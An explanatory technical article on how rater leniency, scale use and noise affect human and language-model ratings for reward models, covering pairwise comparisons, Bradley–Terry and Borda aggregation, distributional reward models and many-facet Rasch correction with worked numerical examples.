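Models can also agree with each other on a scale that works badly. One question asked whether a comment called for violence, with five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Agreement was 0.76 among the models and 0.70 among humans, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the statistical analysis found the steps between the answers out of order, which means that at least one answer was never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. If all the models jump from one end of the scale to the other at about the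 same point, they will agree, but their five answers will carry little more information than a yes or no. Human ratings had a similar problem on a question about genocide, and the dataset's creators reduced its five answers to two.

A single severity figure per model would leave out how severity varied with the target of a comment and the order of the questions. All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily when they targeted Muslims, and generally less readily when they targeted gay people. Asking the questions in reverse order made the four least capable models significantly more severe.

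Adjusting for severity does not make models interchangeable with people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models with eight people who had rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. After the researchers adjusted for each rater's severity, the two groups' quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the comparison included only the seven largest models and the three human experts.

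Cong and colleagues then looked at which ratings remained far from what the adjusted estimates predicted. The summaries that were hard to rate by this measure were mostly different for models and people, with a correlation of 0.15. Models had more trouble judging whether the source article supported a summary, while people had more trouble judging whether a summary was coherent. Because these models give the same score every time under the study's settings, their remaining deviations are not strictly noise. They may reflect a lasting disagreement about the summary, or a single severity estimate per model may be too simple.

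The studies use different scales and measures, so the figures for spread and noise below are only roughly comparable:

| Dataset | Scale | Raters | Spread between raters | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 100 points | About 1,500 people | Unclear, as raters scored different answers | Gaps of 15–90 points in 44 selected repeats |
| PluriHarms | 0–100 | 100 people | SD of about 14 points, including values | 29% of reworded pairs over 15 points apart |
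| Brazilian essays | 0–1000 | 12 models | Range of 219 points, SD of 64 | SD of 43 points between runs |
| Hate speech comments | Mostly 5 answers | 9 models | Range of 1.1 in log-odds | Not measured, one run each |
| News summaries | 1–5 | 8 people, 17 models | Not reported | Typical error of 0.8–0.9 points, including disagreement |

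## Does asking for comparisons instead of scores remove the problem?

Most developers train on choices between two answers, which removes differences in leniency. But other differences between raters remain, and these choices discard much of the information about how strongly people feel.

### Why leniency cancels

Suppose a rater with offset *o* and slope *s* judges answers A and B, whose qualities are q_A and q_B. Leaving out opinions and noise, the gap between the two scores is

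$$(o + s\,q_A) - (o + s\,q_B) = s\,(q_A - q_B)$$

The offset is in both scores, so it cancels out. Ann and Ben from the earlier example therefore choose the same answer from every pair, although Ben scores everything lower. The choice also stays the same if a rater scores all good answers between 90 and 95, or jumps from 20 to 80 at some level of quality, as long as a better answer always gets a higher number.

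The offset cancels because one person judges both answers. If Ann scored both and the company subtracted one score from the other, her offset would also cancel. But choices are harder to misuse, because nobody can average Ann's choices for one system and compare them with Ben's for another.

Comparisons remove the offset, but they also remove information about the overall level of quality. Adding 10 to every score in the Bradley–Terry formula changes none of the predicted choices, so training can recover scores only up to an added constant. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that this is enough for picking the best of several answers, since any scores in the right order would do. But the order doesn't show whether the best answer is safe to release. The constant can also differ from question to question, because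 raters usually compare answers to the same question. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the scores of one reward model trained on comparisons ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A score from such a model can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same question.

### Some raters choose more sharply than others

Comparisons still depend on the rater's slope, s. If raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, its input is s(q_A − q_B), so a steeper slope makes a rater's choices more consistent. When A is better by one unit, a rater with a slope of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and a rater with a slope of 2 picks it 88% of the time.

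This slope differs slightly from the slope of a rating scale, because a choice depends on how large the differences in quality are compared with the rater's noise. Ben uses 15 points for each unit of quality and Ann uses 10, but if his noise is also one and a half times hers, their choices are equally sensitive to differences in quality.

Pooling raters with different slopes distorts the size of the gaps between answers. Suppose half the raters have a slope of 0.5 and half have a slope of 2. Together they pick the better answer 75% of the time when the quality gap is one unit and 91% of the time when it is three. A reward model that fits these percentages still ranks the answers correctly, but it puts them 1.1 points apart in the first case and 2.3 in the second, so tripling the quality gap only about doubles the reward gap.

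The distortion is worse if different raters handle different topics. If the sharp raters judge all the cooking questions and the others judge all the legal ones, a one-unit improvement adds 2 points of reward in cooking and 0.5 in law. With a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the starting model, training that reached its optimum would multiply the odds of the better answer by 7.4 in cooking and by 1.6 in law. Assigning raters to topics at random prevents this.

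In a typical dataset for reward models, each answer usually appears in a single comparison, so nobody can check what percentage of raters would prefer it to the other answer in the pair. The reward model has to infer that percentage from raters' choices between similar answers. Sun and colleagues contrast such data with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, on which 130 models had taken part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each.

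### Graded choices and the order of answers

Some companies also ask how much better the preferred answer is. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters could call an answer slightly better, better or much better than the other. This brings back a kind of scale difference, because each rater has their own thresholds for these words. Suppose Ann says "much better" when the gap in quality is more than one unit, and Ben says it only when the gap is more than three. If the gap is two units, they choose the same answer, but Ann's preference looks stronger.

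These thresholds can affect training. The version of the Bradley–Terry method that worked best for Wang and colleagues multiplies each comparison's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the stated strength of the preference. A rater who calls everything "much better" would have three times as much influence per comparison as one who calls everything "slightly better". Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging several raters' answers.

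Comparisons don't cancel the effect of a reference point that moves between the two answers. If reading a brilliant first answer makes the rater stricter with the second, the rater is judging the two by different standards. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later answer may have made a stronger impression, or that better models may have written more of the second answers.

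Language models can be much more sensitive to order. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. This happened in 47% of about 42,000 pairs. The prompt required the model to name one answer, so these ties show how often its choice depended on the order, although the researchers describe them as hedging.

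Showing each answer first in half of the comparisons stops the order from favoring either one, but the order effect still pulls the average result closer to 50%. If answer A is better than answer B by one unit, and being second is worth another unit, a rater with a slope of 1 picks A 88% of the time when it comes second and 50% when it comes first. The average is 69%, compared with 73% if order had no effect.

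### When a minority feels strongly

Comparisons can also favor the wrong answer when some people care much more than others. Suppose 60% of raters think A is better by one unit and 40% think B is better by five. Most comparisons favor A, but B is better by an average of 1.4 units (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1).

Which answer wins the comparisons depends on how sharply the raters choose:

| Slope of every rater | Share of choices for A |
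|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 53% |
| Always choose the answer they prefer | 60% |

When raters are inconsistent, B wins, because people who mildly prefer A often pick B, while people who strongly prefer B rarely pick A. Inconsistent choices therefore contain some information about how strong the preferences are, and that information disappears as raters become more consistent.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) calculates how bad this can get when users have different preferences and each chooses by their own Bradley–Terry formula. "Distortion" is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility. For RLHF it is at least roughly β, the sharpness of users' choices, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 10, users could get only about a tenth of the achievable average utility. With the penalty,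 distortion can grow exponentially with β or even be unbounded, depending on which pairs people compare. The best possible guarantee is a distortion of about β/2. These are worst cases, and typical results could be far better.

Scores would show that the minority feels strongly, but only if five units meant the same strength of preference for everyone. If the 40% actually prefer B by one unit but have a slope five times as steep, their scores would look exactly the same, and averaging everyone's scores would wrongly favor B. A decisive rater's comparison doesn't record the size of the gap in scores, whether it comes from a steep slope or a strong feeling. Whether strong feelings ought to count for more is a separate question.

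The same difficulty arises between questions, even with a single rater. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three questions. On one question, model A avoids a dangerous medical error, an advantage worth 100. On the other two, model B has better spelling and style, an advantage worth 0.2 each time. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far more useful. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only the winner of each comparison can always find the model a developer would prefer.

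The Bradley–Terry model infers how important an improvement is from how often raters agree, so it treats fixing an obvious spelling mistake as equal to replacing dangerous medical advice with correct advice. Raters prefer the better answer almost 100% of the time in both cases. This matters because training trades questions off against each other. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO and followed 100 test examples, the loss on 27% of them was higher than at the start.

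### What pooled comparisons add up to

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns when its training data omits some of what affects a rater's choice. This missing information, which the paper calls "hidden context", includes who the rater is, what instructions they had and any passing influence on their judgment.

In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot advises high school students on getting into college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US program for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

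With only two answers, this is a majority vote. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another answer. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
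|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B ranks first, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the dataset left out C, A would rank first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers raters saw. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, so a real reward model will only approximate this rule.

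The minority ranking A last doesn't necessarily mean that B deserves to win. Suppose the majority values A, B and C at 10, 0 and −1, while the minority values them at −1, 1 and 0. The average value is then 5.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both the majority and the average favor A, but pooled comparisons still put B first.

Raters who understand the rule also have a reason to lie. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%.

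Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count amounts to giving each answer a percentile, which is the share of answers that a rater likes less, averaged over all raters. This puts all raters on the same scale, whatever their offset, slope or other distortions. But an answer that a rater finds slightly worse than the rest gets the same percentile from that rater as one they find disastrous.

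The ranking matches the order of average utilities if each answer's deviations from its average are independent and follow the same reasonably shaped distribution. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because people differ far more about the grant than about other content. In general, no method can recover even the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. For instance, suppose 60% of raters prefer A by one unit and 40% prefer B by one unit or by five. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the choices are the same in both cases, but A has the higher average utility in the first case and B in the second.

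Given enough data, a model fitted directly to scores recovers their average. But that average includes the raters' offsets and slopes, so it equals average utility only if all raters use the scale the same way.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance of preferring A to B is

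$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. A wide distribution indicates that the value of an answer depends on something the model can't see. Another version predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, so the distribution need not be a bell curve.

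The researchers tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They hid from the model which criterion each rater had used. In the simpler version of the method, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, which showed that the method could detect that information was missing.

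A developer can then be cautious and judge each answer by the low end of its distribution. To test this, the researchers used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often the reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
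| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from the caution, since predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The experiment also mixed two instructions that plainly conflict, and such a conflict is easier to detect than differences between people answering the same question. A wide distribution also does not show what caused it, because raters would split evenly between A and B if half of them firmly preferred each answer or if all of them were guessing.

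### Scores and comparisons side by side

Bansal and colleagues collected scores from 1 to 7 and direct choices for the same 500 pairs of answers. They turned the scores into choices by treating the higher-scored answer as the preferred one. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs when people were the raters, and for 58% of about 42,000 pairs when GPT-3.5 was the rater.

Most of the disagreements involved a tie in one format but not the other. The preferred answer reversed in 14.2% of pairs for people and 8.9% for GPT-3.5.

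The human result is weaker evidence against either format than it looks, because 13 people gave the scores and a different 13 made the choices. If a tie in only one format counts as half an agreement, the scores and choices agreed 63% of the time. By the same measure, one person's choices agreed with the combined choices of three others 62.7% of the time. The comparison between formats combined three people's answers on each side, which should have raised agreement, so the format probably made some difference. But much of the disagreement could have come from using different people.

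GPT-3.5 gave both scores and comparisons, so a change of raters can't explain why the two disagreed. Seeing the answers together may be part of the reason. Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for two answers shown side by side, and in 58% of 500 pairs these scores put the answers in a different order than separate scores did. Raters may use each answer as a reference point for the other, even when they are giving scores.

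They then trained reward models on GPT-3.5's feedback and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. Human raters judged the results against answers from an older OpenAI model. The gains over a randomly chosen answer, in percentage points of win rate, depended on how people judged them:

| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people scored answers |
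|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Comparisons look much better on one test and slightly worse on the other. The table is poor evidence about which format to use today, because these models are several generations old and the feedback included almost twice as many comparisons as scores. It does suggest that a company should not test a reward model only with the format used to train it.

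HelpSteer2-Preference is a better test because its raters scored both answers from 1 to 5 and then said which they preferred and by how much. The two kinds of feedback largely matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two answers had the same score, raters still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons can capture differences too small for a five-point scale.

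Raters' agreement on the raw preferences was only 0.489, where 1 would be perfect. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar answers for each pair, and dropped pairs where even these differed widely or where there was no overall preference. Agreement rose to 0.878. Removing so much disagreement would be expected to raise the figure, so the increase does not show that raters shared the same opinion. For example, if three raters call A better and two call B much better, the procedure keeps the three and records complete agreement.

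The company's researchers trained reward models on both kinds of feedback and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model has to pick the better of two answers:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
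| The same, with an extra adjustment | 94.1 |

Training on scores worked as well as training on comparisons, and comparisons worked better when they included how strongly the rater preferred one answer. Using both worked best, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. But the differences are small, and the test only checks whether the reward model puts two answers to the same question in the right order. It would not show whether the model overestimates improvements on some topics, as it might if its raters' scores rose by different amounts for the same improvement.

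Whitfill and Slocum tried a format between a score and a choice. They asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. Each amount measures the difference between two answers, so the offset cancels, but the slope remains because some people name larger sums than others. To correct for this, they divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which also removes any real difference in how much the raters cared.

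The raters stated how much they would pay, without spending any money, and said this took 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This shows that the amounts contain a consistent signal as well as noise. It doesn't show that the first model better reflects what people value, because that model was trained on the same kind of data used in the test.

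### Can scores help when every scale is distorted?

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that keeping only the order of each rater's scores always loses something, even when raters distort the scale in completely unknown ways. They assume that each rater turns true quality into a score by some increasing function, which an adversary can choose.

In Wang and Shah's simplest case, there are two items and two raters, and a coin flip decides who scores which item. Each rater sees only one item, so there are no rankings, and a method that relies on them can only guess. Always picking the item with the higher score can be no better than guessing. If one rater's scores are all above the other's, the lenient rater's item always gets the higher score, but it is the better item only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can beat guessing in every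 case.

Their solution is to pick the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores:

$$P(\text{pick the higher-scored item}) = \frac{1 + w(d)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example } w(d) = \frac{d}{1+d}$$

where *d* is the size of the gap. Suppose Ann and Ben score answers 3 and 4 from the earlier example, of which answer 3 is better. To keep the numbers small, divide their scores by 10:

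| Assignment | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Gap | Chance of picking answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann scores 3, Ben scores 4 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Ben scores 3, Ann scores 4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 25% |

The average is 57%, which is better than guessing. The rule works because the gap is larger when the lenient rater has the better item. Leniency and quality then both widen the gap, whereas they partly cancel when the lenient rater has the worse item.

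The proof generalizes this. Let *f* be rater 1's function and *g* rater 2's, and let *x* be the quality of the better item and *y* that of the worse one. Both functions are increasing, so the two raters' scores for the better item add up to more than their scores for the worse one:

$$f(x) + g(x) > f(y) + g(y)$$

Moving one term to each side gives

$$f(x) - g(y) > f(y) - g(x)$$

The left side is the better item's lead when rater 1 scores it, and the right side is the worse item's lead when rater 1 scores that item instead. The chance of picking an item rises with its lead, so the rule is more likely to pick the better item in the first assignment than the worse item in the second. Since the two assignments are equally likely, the rule picks the better item more than 50% of the time overall.

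When many raters each score one of two items, Wang and Shah pair the raters, apply the rule to each pair and take a majority vote. This always beats guessing, but comparing average or median scores does not always do so, however many raters there are. For longer lists, they start with a ranking that fits everyone's comparisons, then use the scores to order some neighboring items that the comparisons leave undecided. They prove that if all rankings are equally likely beforehand, this method is more likely to give the exact true ranking than any method that uses comparisons alone.

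Raters must be assigned to answers at random. If Ann always scored answer 4 and Ben always scored answer 3, the rule would be right only 25% of the time. The noise in the scores can have any distribution, but it must be the same for every rater and item, so a rater who is much more careless than the others breaks the assumption. The raters must also agree on the true order. Cara thinks answer 2 is better than answer 1, so no increasing function of a quality scale shared by all the raters can produce her scores.

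The advantage can be very small. In the example with Ann and Ben, the rule is right 57% of the time if their scores are divided by 10, but only 52% of the time with their original scores. Wang and Shah also simulated two raters scoring items with qualities between 0 and 1. In one case both raters were perfectly accurate, and in the other one rater's scores were a full unit too high. The version of the rule that did best with the biased rater was right about 54% of the time in that case. With two accurate raters it was right only about 62% of the time, although picking the higher score would always have been right.

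Wang and Shah had conference reviewers and careful laboratory tests in mind. They exclude quick online tasks, in which a worker's scores may not match that worker's own ranking, and some AI feedback is closer to those tasks. A company that can show both answers to the same rater should do that instead of relying on this rule, because under the same assumptions and without noise, a rater who scores both always puts them in the right order.

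## How do statistical models estimate a rater's severity and remove it?

Comparisons remove leniency only when the same rater judges both answers. A company has to estimate each rater's severity from the scores if it already has a large set of them, or if it needs to know how good an answer is and not just which of two is better.

### Subtracting each rater's average

The simplest correction is mean-centring, which subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores. Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the rater's scores also corrects for slope. This gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations a score is above or below the rater's average.

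Both corrections work well if everyone scores the same answers. In the earlier four-answer example, Ann and Ben have different averages (75 and 57.5) but identical z-scores of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Cara's z-scores are the same four numbers in a different order, so the correction preserves her disagreement about how the answers rank.

Now suppose Ann scores only the two best answers and Ben only the two worst:

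| Answer | Quality | Rater | Score | Score minus rater's average | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Ann | 90 | +5 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | Ann | 80 | −5 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | Ben | 50 | +7.5 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | Ben | 35 | −7.5 | −1 |

The raw scores ranked the answers correctly. After mean-centring, answer 3 comes first, although both raters think it is worse than answers 1 and 2. With z-scores, it ties with answer 1. Both corrections treat the difference in quality between the two batches as if it were a difference in severity.

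### Why normalizing reviewers did harm at ICML 2012

Assigning answers to raters at random makes the batches equally good on average, but small batches can still differ a lot by chance. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." Langford attributed this to the quality of the assigned papers varying much more from one reviewer to the next than the reviewers' generosity did.

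Langford gave no figures, but Cortes and Lawrence's variances for NeurIPS (1.28 for quality, 0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for opinions) show how this can happen. Each reviewer scored about four papers. To correct one of those scores, an analyst has to judge the reviewer's offset from the other three. Their average contains the offset, but it also contains the quality of those three papers and the reviewer's opinions of them, which have a variance of

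$$\frac{1.28 + 1.27}{3} = 0.85$$

The correction removes an error with a variance of 0.24 and adds one with a variance of 0.85, so the correlation between a single score and the paper's quality falls from 0.68 to 0.61. With these variances, mean-centring helps only when each reviewer has at least 12 papers.

Shrinkage is a gentler method that pulls each reviewer's estimated offset toward the average of all reviewers, more strongly for reviewers who scored few papers. The bell curves that Cortes and Lawrence assumed have this effect, so their correction did not have the same problem.

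Many paid raters score hundreds of answers, so chance differences between their batches should be small. But systematic differences do not shrink with more data. If a lawyer gets all the hard legal questions and the models answer them badly, the lawyer will look severe however many answers they score.

### Estimating severity from shared answers

A better method uses answers that several raters have judged. Suppose Ann and Ben each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Let the odds that a rater accepts an answer be e^(θ − ρ), where θ is the answer's quality and ρ is the rater's severity. For any one answer, if the two raters judge independently,

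$$\frac{P(\text{only Ann accepts it})}{P(\text{only Ben accepts it})} = \frac{e^{\theta - \rho_{Ann}}}{e^{\theta - \rho_{Ben}}} = e^{\rho_{Ben} - \rho_{Ann}}$$

The answer's quality cancels out, just as a rater's offset cancels out of a comparison. If Ann accepts 30 answers that Ben rejects, and Ben accepts 10 that Ann rejects, the ratio is 3, so Ben is more severe by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 logits. If the answers they both rated were all very good, Ann and Ben would disagree on fewer of them and the estimate would be less precise, but Ben would not look more lenient.

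### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model extends this idea to scales with several categories and to ratings on several criteria. John Michael Linacre introduced it in 1989 for exams that human judges mark, and a "facet" is anything that influences a rating, such as the rater or the criterion. In the standard form, which Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, apply to essays,

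$$\log \frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that rater *j* gives output *n* category *k* instead of the category just below it on criterion *i*. The right side has four terms:

- θ is the quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. If outputs find it harder to earn a high score for accuracy than for coherence, accuracy has the higher δ.
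- ρ is the severity of the rater.
- τ is the threshold for the category, which sets how hard it is to get a *k* instead of a *k* − 1.

All four are measured in logits, so raising severity by one logit has the same effect as lowering quality by one logit. Software searches for the values that make the observed ratings most probable.

As an example, take a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good), with thresholds of −1 for "fair" and 1 for "good". An output has a quality of 1, and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. For a rater of average severity, the log odds of "fair" over "poor" are 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, and the log odds of "good" over "fair" are 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. "Fair" is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "poor" and exactly as likely as "good". The same calculation for a lenient and a severe rater gives:

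| Rater | Severity | Poor | Fair | Good | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 1% | 27% | 72% | 2.71 |
| Average | 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2.40 |
| Severe | 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.00 |

The severe rater scores this output 0.4 points lower than the average rater does. On an excellent output with a quality of 4, the gap would be less than 0.1, because nearly everyone would give it a 3. Adjusting each rater's scores by a fixed number of points doesn't account for this crowding at the ends of the scale.

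To report results on the original scale, analysts often calculate the expected score for an output from a rater of average severity. Bannò, Knill and Gales call this the "fair average" in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026). In the example, it is 2.40 regardless of which rater scored the output.

### How centrality shows in the thresholds

The standard form gives every rater the same thresholds, so it corrects for severity but not for centrality. A common extension estimates separate thresholds for each rater. Suppose a rater of average severity has thresholds of −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1. This rater calls the output in the example "fair" 87% of the time, compared with 47% for the average rater, and would also call an output of quality −1 "fair" 87% of the time. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate centrality, and closely spaced ones indicate extremity.

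Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contradict themselves about how centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, affects a rater's thresholds. They first write that central raters have compressed thresholds, and then that a larger standard deviation of a rater's thresholds indicates centrality. Eckes and Jin confirm the second statement. A central rater puts a wide range of quality in the middle categories, which pushes the lower thresholds down and the upper ones up. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the second statement in their analysis, so the mistake does not affect their results.

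Eckes and Jin use a model by Jin and Wang that multiplies the thresholds τ by a single number ω for each rater. The central rater in the example has an ω of 3. Estimating one ω per rater needs much less data than estimating every threshold for every rater. In Jin and Wang's simulations, ignoring differences in centrality biased the other estimates, but allowing for them when there were none did little harm. In the essay data, correcting for centrality as well as severity changed the order of the examinees.

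### Checking whether a rater fits the model

The model predicts an average score for each rating, so an analyst can check how far a rater's actual scores *x* are from the expected scores *E*. The usual measure is infit:

$$\text{infit}_j = \frac{\sum (x - E)^2}{\sum \text{Var}(x)}$$

The denominator is the variation the model predicts from chance, so infit should be about 1. A higher value means the rater is more erratic than the model predicts. A lower value means the scores are too predictable, which can indicate centrality or a halo effect. A related measure, outfit, gives every rating equal weight, so it is more sensitive to unexpected scores on outputs that are very good or very bad for that rater.

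Central raters score good outputs lower than expected and bad outputs higher, so their deviations from the expected scores correlate negatively with those scores. This correlation is a more specific sign of centrality, and in a simulation that Eckes and Jin describe, it identified central raters better than infit did.

Using fit to exclude raters requires a cutoff, and a strict one can exclude most of them. Bannò and colleagues used scores that 80 trained raters had each given to 140 essays, overall and on ten aspects of writing. They kept only the 12 raters whose infit was between 0.5 and 1.5 on all eleven scores. Agreement on the overall score rose from 0.30 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. But some increase was likely, because the procedure removes raters whose scores differ from what the others' scores predict. Cara could fail this test because of her objection to answer 1, even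 if she read it more carefully than anyone else.

### Linking the raters

The model can compare the severity of two raters who judged none of the same answers if other raters connect them. If Ben is 1.1 logits more severe than Ann on the answers they share, and Dev is 0.5 logits more severe than Ben on other answers, the model estimates that Dev is 1.6 logits more severe than Ann. It cannot place raters on one scale if no such chain connects them.

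Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, a help page for a program that fits the model, gives an example in which raters 1 and 2 score three examinees and raters 3 and 4 score four others. If an analyst added one logit to both the severity of raters 3 and 4 and the ability of their four examinees, every predicted rating would stay the same, because the two changes cancel out in the formula. The analyst therefore can't tell from the data whether the second pair of raters is harsher or its examinees are weaker, and more ratings under the same arrangement would not help.

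According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a missing link does not affect the fit statistics or standard errors, so these usual checks do not reveal the problem. The program reports one of infinitely many equally good solutions, and an analyst can choose among them only by adding an assumption. If the organizers assigned examinees at random, the analyst can reasonably assume that both groups are equally able on average. Otherwise the analyst might assume that the two pairs of raters are equally severe, which could lead to the opposite conclusion about the examinees. The Winsteps page recommends trying both assumptions.

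It is better to find the gap while people are still rating. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* recommends starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, so that organizers can still change who rates what.

Raters who share outputs must also disagree in both directions for the model to estimate a finite difference in severity. If Ann accepted 30 answers that Ben rejected, and Ben accepted none that Ann rejected, the ratio would be 30 to 0 and the estimated difference would be infinite.

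Linking raters can take little extra scoring. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all the raters in a scoring session for the Test of Spoken English scored six benchmark recordings on top of their normal work. Even smaller sets of these recordings were enough to put all raters and examinees on one scale. But when the link is minimal, one rater's unusual opinion of one recording can noticeably shift that rater's estimated severity. A company with two contractors would be wise to send far more than six answers to both.

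### A large project designed for linking

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues planned the links before collecting any ratings for *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020). They paid 11,143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Workers answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, whether it dehumanized a group and whether it called for violence.

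Each worker rated 26 comments. Twenty were new, and each of these was rated by four workers. The other six came from a small reference set shared across the project, so each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. The researchers made sure that every batch ranged from mild to very hateful, which prevented a worker from looking harsh or lenient because of an unusual batch. They then checked that the ratings connected all raters and comments in a single network. No rater or comment was more than six steps from any other, where a step is one rater judging one comment.

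As on Sachdeva and Boudol's scale, a severe rater in this project is one who is slower to call a comment hateful.

Kennedy and colleagues removed 31.6% of the workers, leaving 7,619. They excluded anyone whose infit was below 0.37 or above 1.9, a much looser rule than Bannò's. They also excluded anyone who said that fewer than 20% of the comments were about an identity group, because the six reference comments, which were about such groups, made up 23%. Other reasons for exclusion included the time a worker took and an extreme estimated severity. Excluding people for severity is odd in a project that corrects for it, although an extreme estimate could also reflect careless answers.

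The reported reliability was 0.94 for both the comments' scores and the raters' severities. Reliability here is the share of the variation in the estimates that is not estimation error. For severities, the high figure means that the raters differed in severity and that the model could measure those differences precisely, not that the raters agreed.

Both figures are probably somewhat too high. The model treats one worker's ten answers about a comment as independent evidence, but a worker who misreads a comment may get several of them wrong together. Kennedy and colleagues say that a model of such dependence would estimate reliability more accurately. The ten questions all fitted the model well, with infit between 0.85 and 1.10, but only after the researchers removed workers and merged answer options that raters couldn't tell apart.

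The researchers then trained neural networks to predict hatefulness from a comment's text. One version learned to predict individual raters' answers to the ten questions. Each training example contained the comment, one rater's estimated severity, and that rater's answers. A comment with four raters therefore appeared four times with the same text but different severities, such as 0.9, −0.1, −0.5 and 1.2. This let the network attribute differences between the four sets of answers to the raters. Finally, the researchers used the difficulties and thresholds from the Rasch model to turn the predicted answers into one score. Sachdeva (2022) points out in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that such a network can also predict how raters of different severity would judge a new comment.

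A simpler version predicted the comment's corrected score directly, without using the raters' severities. Its typical error was 1.08 points, compared with 1.12 for the best version that used severity, and both versions' predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the corrected scores. Correcting the scores before training therefore seems to have been enough to predict hatefulness, though only the more complicated network can predict answers for a particular kind of rater.

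### Does the correction of OpenAI's summary ratings hold up?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the same kind of model to reanalyze 6,312 ratings of OpenAI's news summaries, which covered accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Their reanalysis moved two systems trained on human feedback ahead of T5.

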